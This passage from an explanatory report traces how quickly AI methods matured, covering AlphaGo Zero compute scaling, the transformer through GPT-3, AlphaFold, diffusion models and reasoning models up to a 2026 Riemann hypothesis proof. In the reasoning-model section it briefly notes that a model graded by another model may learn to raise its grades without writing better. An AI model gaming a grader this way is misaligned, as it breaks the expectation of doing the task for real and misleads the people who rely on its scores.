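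Greenblatt then expressed the gap in standard deviations. If 100,000 people play seriously and their skill follows a bell curve, the thousandth-best player is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best is about 4.3. He put the difference at 1.9. Forty hours of training use 2.7 times as much compute as fifteen, which is an increase of about 0.43 orders of magnitude. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives more than four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, he estimated from exam results that language models gained about one standard deviation per tenfold increase between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

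He did not take the higher figure at face value, and his own estimate from AlphaGo Zero was two to four. A curve from a single run can mislead because developers choose a network size that suits the end of the run. Someone who wanted only a 2,400-level player would train a smaller network and reach that level with less compute, so the true compute ratio between the two levels is probably greater than 2.7. The 40-day run supports this, since its larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach both levels.

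Greenblatt also mentioned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually cut it late in a run, and the program's strength then jumps for reasons unrelated to the extra compute. This probably matters little here because AlphaGo Zero's first cut came after 400,000 of its 700,000 steps. At a steady pace, that would be around hour 41, just after the stretch he measured.

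Search during play also complicates the comparison. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, close to Fan Hui's level. Greenblatt suggested that without search the gain might be closer to one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute, the same as for language models. The ratings along the curve also come mostly from games between successive versions of one program, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

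Of all the cases, this run comes closest to Byrnes's lower limit of zero, in which a single training run goes from unimpressive to superhuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from it in their debate about sudden takeoff. But the run came two years after the Fan Hui match, and by then DeepMind already had a program that could beat every human player. The team had also used a preliminary run to tune the search settings. The 25 hours between Greenblatt's two points therefore cover only training with a finished method, not the time people took to find that method.

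### What copying cost

Other groups soon reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method from the published papers. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on thousands of GPUs for about two weeks, while Leela Zero, an open-source project, used volunteers' computers. Neither project greatly reduced the amount of computation the method required.

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed KataGo, an open-source Go program whose main early run took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. According to the KataGo project page, the resulting network was slightly stronger than Facebook's. Jang estimated that KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong program from scratch by a factor of 40, though he was not certain that it was as strong as AlphaGo Zero. Image recognition took seven years, from 2012 to 2019, to achieve a similar reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Some of KataGo's techniques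 are general, but part of its efficiency came from features and training targets specific to Go, the kind of knowledge that DeepMind had removed.

By 2026 one person could build a strong Go program with AI help. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that his best model won 77 percent of 104 games against a recent KataGo release. A company donated the computing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that work which had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing, and he gave much of the credit to AI coding tools.

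Unlike DeepMind in 2015, Jang also knew that the method worked and could consult ten years of papers and free code. His GPUs were so much faster than Wu's that he suspected some of KataGo's tricks no longer mattered. He recommends that anyone building such a program first train it on human games or on games played by an existing Go program, so that its value estimates are sound before self-play begins.

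Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran most of Jang's experiments. Jang found it very good at tuning settings, rewriting code to raise a score, and carrying out any experiment he described. It was poor at choosing what to try next and recognising dead ends, and he often had to spot the signs of a bug before it could find the cause.

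## How did language models get from the transformer to GPT-3 in about three years?

The third fast case is also the most expensive. The first working demonstration was the transformer, a network for processing text that eight Google researchers published in June 2017. GPT-3, published in May 2020, counts here as the mature system, so maturation took 35 months. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built GPT-3 using the method Google had published. Training compute rose about 45,000-fold between the two systems, far more than in image recognition.

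### Self-attention

To translate a word correctly, a program has to relate it to other words. In "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", "it" means the dog, so a French translation needs the pronoun *il* (for the dog) rather than *elle* (for the ball).

Before 2017 the best translation programs mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and compute a new summary of it from each token and the previous summary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network can't compute a summary until it has finished the previous one. This leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused and makes training time grow with the length of the text. Each later update can also erase information about an early word.

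Researchers had already added a mechanism called attention to recurrent networks, so that the network could look back at earlier words directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their design, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It then calculates

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

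where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for each token is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Suppose the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and ignore all but three of the words. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

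| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| ball | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5), or about (7.1, 2.9). The new representation of "it" is now much closer to "dog" than to "ball". The network learns this without a hand-written rule about pronouns, as training adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values until the network's predictions improve.

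Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. Very large scores push the softmax into a nearly flat region, where the weights hardly learn. The S-shaped curves that AlexNet's developers replaced had a similar problem.

The calculation for "it" does not need the output for "dog" or "ball", so a GPU can process every token in a layer at the same time. To train on next-token prediction, the network masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which lets it make a prediction at every position without access to the answer. One pass through a 1,000-token text therefore yields about 1,000 predictions to learn from. This advantage applies to training, since a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

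Self-attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs. For a sentence of 50 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers, it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer, but for very long texts it needs more. Attention also doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a signal marking each token's position. They put ResNet's shortcuts around every attention step.

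### Eight people and eight GPUs

The transformer's first success was in translation. Vaswani and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a program's output matches human translations. From English to German, the transformer scored 28.4, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, which combined several networks. From English to French it scored 41.8, against 41.3. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. By the team's estimate, the best earlier French system had used about fifty times as much compute. (They put the transformer's own figure at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by multiplying chip time by chip speed, about three times what a direct count of operations gives.)

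All eight authors did the work at Google, and their contribution statement shows how they divided it. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled formula above. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez rewrote the software, which greatly sped up everyone's experiments.

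### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI's first contribution was a way to train a language model mostly on unlabelled text. Most language programs learned each task from thousands of examples that people had labelled, and many tasks had no such collection. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labels because the text already contains each next token. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, training each one briefly on labelled examples of a single task.

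The result, now known as GPT-1, beat the best existing systems, many of them purpose-built, on 9 of 12 tests. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 77.6 to 86.5 percent. Others had already pre-trained recurrent networks this way, so the new step was to combine pre-training with the transformer and show that one model could serve many tasks. The paper had four authors. According to OpenAI, pre-training took a month on eight GPUs, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI noted in its announcement that it had used only a single machine and 5 gigabytes of text, so there was plenty of room for improvement with more compute and data.

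GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called it "a direct scale-up of GPT", with over ten times the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and over ten times the data. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected 8 million web pages by following links that Reddit users had approved. They made small changes to the network, such as doubling the amount of text it could process at once to 1,024 tokens.

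GPT-2 could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. Web pages contain many examples of translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so a model that learns to predict them also learns something about those tasks. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It could also write coherent paragraphs, but only about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

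The team also trained three smaller models on the same pages, so their results show the effect of size alone. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, with 117 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 46 percent right. The next two got 55 and 60 percent, and the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 63 percent. Even the largest model was still improving when training stopped.

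### The scaling laws and the decision to build GPT-3

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this pattern into a formula. They measured a model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as

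L = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. A reduction of 5 percent is small, but it recurred with almost every doubling across six orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network mattered little. A 6-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers, provided it had about as many parameters.

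The formula let OpenAI estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. For a model the size of GPT-3, which has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, it gives a loss about 30 percent lower than GPT-2's. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

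*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3's size to this advice, and the record supports the link. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In it, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the scaling paper as their reason for training a much larger model on far fewer tokens than was usual. They also reasoned that if loss fell smoothly with scale, the ability to pick up new tasks might improve too. The formula did not predict that ability, so they trained eight models of increasing size to check.

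But the scaling paper was probably not the only reason. OpenAI had expected gains from more compute since GPT-1, and by early 2020 other developers had reached 17 billion parameters. The scaling paper and the GPT-3 paper appeared only four months apart, so work on them must have overlapped. The formula helped people who already favoured a large purchase to justify it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave advice on dividing compute between model size and training text that turned out to be wrong. In 2022 researchers found that developers should increase both at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. By the later rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. OpenAI was right that scale would help, but its model was more than three times too large for the compute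 used to train it.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A user who wanted translations could type several English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2.

The LAMBADA test requires exactly one word to complete a passage, but a language model may continue with several. GPT-3 got 76 percent right without examples and 86 percent after seeing completed passages that made the format clear. Examples cut the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20 points, so they helped only when the model was large enough.

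| System | Published | Authors | Parameters | Training text | Training compute | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 8 | 213 million | Up to 36 million sentence pairs | 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Better translation from faster training |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 4 | 117 million | 7,000 books | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | One pre-trained model for many tasks |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | About 10²¹ FLOP | Tasks without fine-tuning |
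| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Learning from examples in the input |

The GPT-2 figure is a rough estimate based on the number of chips and the training time. The GPT-3 figure is based on a rule from Kaplan and colleagues' paper that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The GPT-3 estimate is about the same as the one for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

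The transformer changed the network's design, and GPT-1 changed how developers trained it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly made the model bigger. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, except that some layers used a form of attention that needs less computation because it compares each token only with nearby ones. They also doubled the maximum input length again. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked that GPT-3 "didn't change too much at all about the model" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). So the main ideas were in place after one year, and enlarging the model took nearly two more.

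Enlarging the model still took skilled work. The team filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes and removed duplicates. The model was too big for any single GPU, so they split its layers, and the calculations within each layer, across many GPUs. A bug left some test questions in the training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on the scores.

### From four authors to hundreds

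OpenAI's author lists grew from 4 people for GPT-1 to 6 for GPT-2 and 31 for GPT-3. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever are on all three. If everyone listed on a paper had worked full time on it since the previous milestone, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would have taken about 4 person-years each and GPT-3 about 39. The total of 47 is close to the 60 for image recognition and 54 for Go, but GPT-3 accounts for more than four fifths of it. The total excludes Google's work before June 2017 and the work of the Microsoft engineers who supplied the computers for GPT-3.

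The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits hundreds of people by name, then thanks the finance, legal and recruiting teams and adds that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to GPT-4". The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has separate headings for lawyers and for the people who wrote the blog post. Earlier papers left out such jobs, so the jump from 31 names to hundreds exaggerates the growth in research staff. But long lists are now normal even for smaller models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models that Google lets anyone download, names about a hundred contributors before its alphabetical list reaches K.

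Small-team work ended somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Six people published GPT-2 after a final training run that cost about $43,000, and Rethink Priorities' estimate for GPT-3's final run is about 280 times as much. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one expert compared GPT-3 to experiments at particle accelerators. Separate teams had to run the experiments, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and test the model for bias and misuse. The 31 people who published GPT-3 were still a small group by the standards of a large company, but they needed a budget and a computing cluster that very few others could get.

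### Where to stop the clock

The time to maturity depends far more on the choice of endpoint here than in image recognition. From the transformer, it took five years and five months to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and about nine and a half years to reach the AI agents of late 2026, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. These agents still descend from the transformer, and the method is still improving.

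GPT-3 can reasonably be called the end of one phase, because it settled the recipe of pre-training a very large transformer on web text and giving it tasks in plain language. The case for calling it mature is weaker, because on many tests in 2020 it scored lower than smaller models fine-tuned for those tasks. On one set of factual questions from web searches, it got 30 percent right, compared with 37 percent for a fine-tuned model of 11 billion parameters and 45 percent for a system that could look up documents.

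Later developers also added new kinds of training, first to make models follow instructions and then to make them reason at length before answering. Progress after 2020 therefore came from new methods as well as larger models, and the claim that language models matured in three years would be hard to defend in 2026.

The start date is also debatable. The 2017 transformer only translated sentences and analysed their grammar. If the paradigm is the general-purpose language model, GPT-1 is a better first demonstration, and the time to GPT-3 is only 23 months.

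### The falling cost of GPT-2

Training a model to match GPT-2 has become far cheaper. Karpathy's free program nanochat trains a model from scratch until it matches GPT-2 on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he calculated that OpenAI's original run used 32 TPUs for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 nanochat matched GPT-2 in three hours on eight GPUs for $73, about 600 times less. By March, according to the *nanochat* project page, it took two hours and cost $48, after a contributor switched to a better collection of training text.

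Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggested that the factor of 600 might break down into 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the calculations more efficiently, and 8 from better text. He offered these numbers as a plausibility check and did not measure them. In the March result, changing the text alone cut the training time by about a quarter, which supports his point about better text.

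The pace resembles that of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown's figures imply that matching AlexNet became about 480 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, counting both better algorithms and cheaper computing. The $73 covers only the final run, not the many failed experiments Karpathy ran to get there. He took most of his improvements from an earlier open project in which volunteers competed to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible.

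The nanochat run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-1. By arithmetic alone, GPT-1's eight GPUs could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 in about two weeks in 2018, a year before OpenAI published GPT-2. But OpenAI lacked the later algorithms and carefully chosen text that nanochat uses.

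## Did protein folding, image generation and reasoning models mature as fast?

Measured like the earlier cases, all three took about two years. DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which predict the shapes of proteins, went from a clear lead over their rivals to nearly the accuracy of laboratory experiments in 24 months. Diffusion models, which generate images, took 26 months to go from the paper that made them competitive to a free program that anyone could run. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, took 26 months to go from OpenAI's o1-preview to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

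| Case | First working demonstration | System taken as mature | Time | Training compute of the mature system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | AlphaFold, December 2018 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 24 months | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per network |
| Image generation | Denoising diffusion, June 2020 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 26 months | About 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024 | The model behind the Riemann proof, November 2026 | 26 months | Not published |

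However, all three had a head start. AlphaFold drew on decades of public data, diffusion models had existed for five years before they attracted much interest, and the reasoning models were built from finished language models.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone.

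Since 1994, researchers have tested their protein-folding programs in CASP, a contest held every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and programs still could not accurately predict the shapes of the hardest proteins.

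The contest's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The judges lay the predicted shape over the true one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, then average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. A prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent inside the four limits scores 77.5. A prediction that scores above about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure found by experiment.

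At CASP13 in 2018, the first AlphaFold won the category for the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total as 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. These totals sum how many standard deviations each prediction was above the average entry, so they measure a team's lead rather than its accuracy. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 across all proteins and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. On the hardest proteins, DeepMind's median accuracy score (GDT) rose from just under 60 to 87 between the two contests.

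*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) also reported the error in ångströms. AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

#### What DeepMind redesigned

Both versions used evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, mutations in one often accompany mutations in the other, because the pair still has to fit. Programs can therefore line up the same protein from many species, find positions that change together, and predict that they are close in space.

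The first AlphaFold treated this as an image problem. A deep convolutional network turned a grid of these correlations into a grid of distances between each pair of amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted the distances.

DeepMind kept almost none of this in AlphaFold 2. The new network uses two tables, one holding the related sequences and the other holding the network's inferences about each pair of amino acids. Each of its 48 blocks of layers uses attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to pass information between the tables. The distance from amino acid A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the network updates its estimate for each pair using the triangles that pair forms with each of the other amino acids.

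A second part of the network turns the tables into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at one point, then moves and rotates each into place. The whole network then runs three more times, each time taking its previous output as input. Because a single network goes from sequences to positions, training can adjust every part of it to reduce the error in the final shape.

The AlphaFold 2 team also trained the network on its own predictions. They used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had solved, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the known structures.

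Jumper and colleagues removed AlphaFold 2's components one at a time and found that many contributed to its accuracy. This suggests that its success did not depend on a single key insight. Attention came from language models, and the new parts mostly adapted it to what biologists already knew about proteins.

#### The public data

By 2021 experimenters had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and placed them in a free archive, the Protein Data Bank. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, "after decades of effort", experimental structures covered 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins.

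AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, before the first AlphaFold competed at CASP13. Newer experiments therefore can't explain the jump in accuracy between CASP13 and CASP14. The improvement came from a network that made better use of structures that were already public.

Accuracy also depended on sequence data. The team helped build a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from soil and sea water. Removing both this database and a similar one lowered the average GDT on the CASP14 proteins by 6.1 points, but removing either one alone lowered it by less than a point. Accuracy also dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

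#### Team and computing

The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, all but one at DeepMind. If all of them had worked full time for the two years between the contests, the total would be 68 person-years, a little more than for image recognition or Go. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, is one of the 34.

Training one network took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-3. The full system took several times as much because it combined five networks. DeepMind could have afforded far more, so computing power probably did not limit the project's final run.

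AlphaFold 2 was still weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in May 2024, handles many such combinations. Using it as the endpoint would make the maturation time about five and a half years. AlphaFold 3 generates protein shapes with a diffusion model, which by then was the dominant method for image generation.

### Image generation

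A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise, which looks like the static on an old television, to a real photograph until nothing recognisable is left. A neural network learns to remove that noise. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

Four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the diffusion method in March 2015. It attracted little attention because generative adversarial networks, introduced a year earlier, soon made much sharper pictures. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that diffusion could match or beat these networks on a standard test. Stable Diffusion followed in August 2022.

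#### Adding and removing noise

The noise comes in steps, 1,000 of them in the 2020 work, but the program can jump straight to any step. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) gives the formula

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise and xₜ is the noisy image at step t. The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, so the image fades out as the noise takes over.

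Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8, its noise is −0.5, and ᾱₜ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. If it predicts −0.4, reversing the formula gives an original value of (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.725, slightly below the true 0.8. A prediction of the noise therefore also gives an estimate of the clean image, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) points out.

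The program generates an image from pure noise, with no original to recover. That noise could have come from almost any picture, so the network's first prediction is a blurry average of many possibilities. The program therefore moves only a small way towards this prediction, adds a little fresh noise and runs the network again. Repeating these steps gradually produces a particular picture, and a different random start leads to a different one.

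#### What changed in 2020

The basic procedure of 2020 was the same as in 2015. The main change was in what the network had to minimise. The 2015 method used a formula from probability theory that measured how well each denoising step matched the ideal one. Ho, Jain and Abbeel had the network predict the noise itself, and trained it to reduce the plain squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's guess. This simpler loss gives less weight to steps with very little noise, which are easy, and so more weight to the hard ones. According to *Diffused Task-Agnostic Milestone Planner* (2023), it also makes training more stable.

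In the 2020 work, the three researchers isolated the effect of the loss by training the same kind of network to predict noise with both losses. They then measured how far the statistics of its images were from those of real photographs. The distance fell from 13.5 with the older loss to 3.2 with the simpler one, so a one-line change turned a mediocre image generator into one of the best available.

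Besides a different loss from the 2015 version, the 2020 network had residual shortcuts, which Microsoft published nine months after the first diffusion paper. It also had attention layers and ran on much faster chips. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon of Stanford had developed a closely related method, which beat its rivals on one measure of image quality in July 2019. Counting from their result would make the maturation time about three years.

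#### From three researchers to mass use

The 2020 paper is one of the best examples of a small group making a decisive improvement. The group had a young scientist's award from the US Navy's research office and a graduate fellowship, and Google lent them the chips. Training their model of small images took less than eleven hours on eight TPU cores, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly less than the original transformer needed.

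Stable Diffusion came from another small group, five researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg and at the company Runway. Their design reduced the computation needed to generate large images. The program compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid with 48 times fewer numbers, adds and removes noise in that grid, and then expands the result into a full picture. A text-processing network built by OpenAI steers the process towards the user's description.

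A few people could design this system, but they relied on others for computing and data. The start-up Stability AI paid for about 150,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP. LAION, a volunteer organisation, had collected billions of captioned images from the web. Training compute had risen about 9,000-fold in 26 months, partly because the new model made much larger images. As in image recognition, the lead had passed between teams that published their methods.

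By 2024 diffusion had spread well beyond image generation. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu et al., 2024) lists video, weather forecasting, and the design of proteins and materials among its uses.

#### Seven years or two

Diffusion models took seven years and five months to mature counting from March 2015, or 26 months counting from June 2020. The later date fits the standard used for the other cases, because the 2015 version could not match its rivals. Counting diffusion from its invention would also be inconsistent with counting convolutional networks from AlexNet, which came three decades after they were invented.

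The 26-month figure leaves out the five quiet years, which matter to a forecaster because nobody could have known then that diffusion was about to take over. Plenty of other methods looked equally unpromising, and many still do. Byrnes also starts counting only once a method is already impressive, so his two years are more comparable to the 26 months. The longer figure is the relevant one for estimating how long a published idea can take to catch on.

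### Reasoning models

Earlier language models mainly learned to imitate text. Reasoning models are further trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. AlphaGo learned in a similar way from wins and losses.

The method needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution or run code on test cases. Essays are harder to judge because a second model would have to grade them, and the model in training may learn to get higher grades without writing any better.

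OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but kept most of its method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own model the following January. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had learned only to predict the next token. The first version, called R1-Zero, learned as follows:

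1. The model receives a problem and writes 16 separate answers, each beginning with its reasoning.
2. A simple program gives each answer a reward r for a correct result and for keeping to the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group, using A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step.

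If four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When fewer answers are correct, each correct one gets a larger A, which concentrates learning on problems the model can only just solve.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore has to start with a model that sometimes succeeds by chance, and a network with random weights would never succeed. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam with whole-number answers. After 10,400 training steps and about 5 million answers, R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent.

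R1-Zero's answers became longer during training, although no one had shown it how to reason. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The model also began to switch between English and Chinese mid-argument, and its reasoning was often hard to read. For the finished model, R1, the team added training on readable examples and on ordinary tasks such as writing. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, about the same as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

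#### From o1-preview to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, its best general model at the time, solved 9 percent of the AIME problems on a single attempt. The early version released that day, o1-preview, solved 45 percent, and the full o1 solved 74 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and when the trained model had more time to think.

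OpenAI extended both in o3, which it released seven months later. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The statement refers to reinforcement learning, not to the total compute used to train o3. If reinforcement learning had used 5 percent as much compute as the original training, for example, a tenfold increase would have raised the total by only about 43 percent.

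In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, as Willison noted. Contestants have to write proofs several pages long, so a program can't grade them by checking a number against an answer key. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's entry.

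Research mathematics followed within a year and a half. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first fairly famous problem solved by a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

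On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

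The human contribution to these results varied. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The company credited the argument to an internal Claude model, and its researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the proof passed three independent checkers.

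| Date | System or result | Named people |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 21 "foundational" and 47 "core" research contributors, and many others |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 18 core contributors and more than 100 others |
| April 2025 | o3 | More than 200, in a single list |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's Olympiad result | 3 |
| July 2025 | DeepMind's Olympiad result | At least 12 technical leads |
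| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1, with Claude |

The small numbers in this table show how little labour it can take to get a new result from a mature system, but they are little help in estimating the labour needed to build one. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes three people, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who worked for two months, or half a person-year. They began with a general-purpose reasoning model and the training methods that their colleagues had spent years developing. Alpöge likewise used a model that a large company had built.

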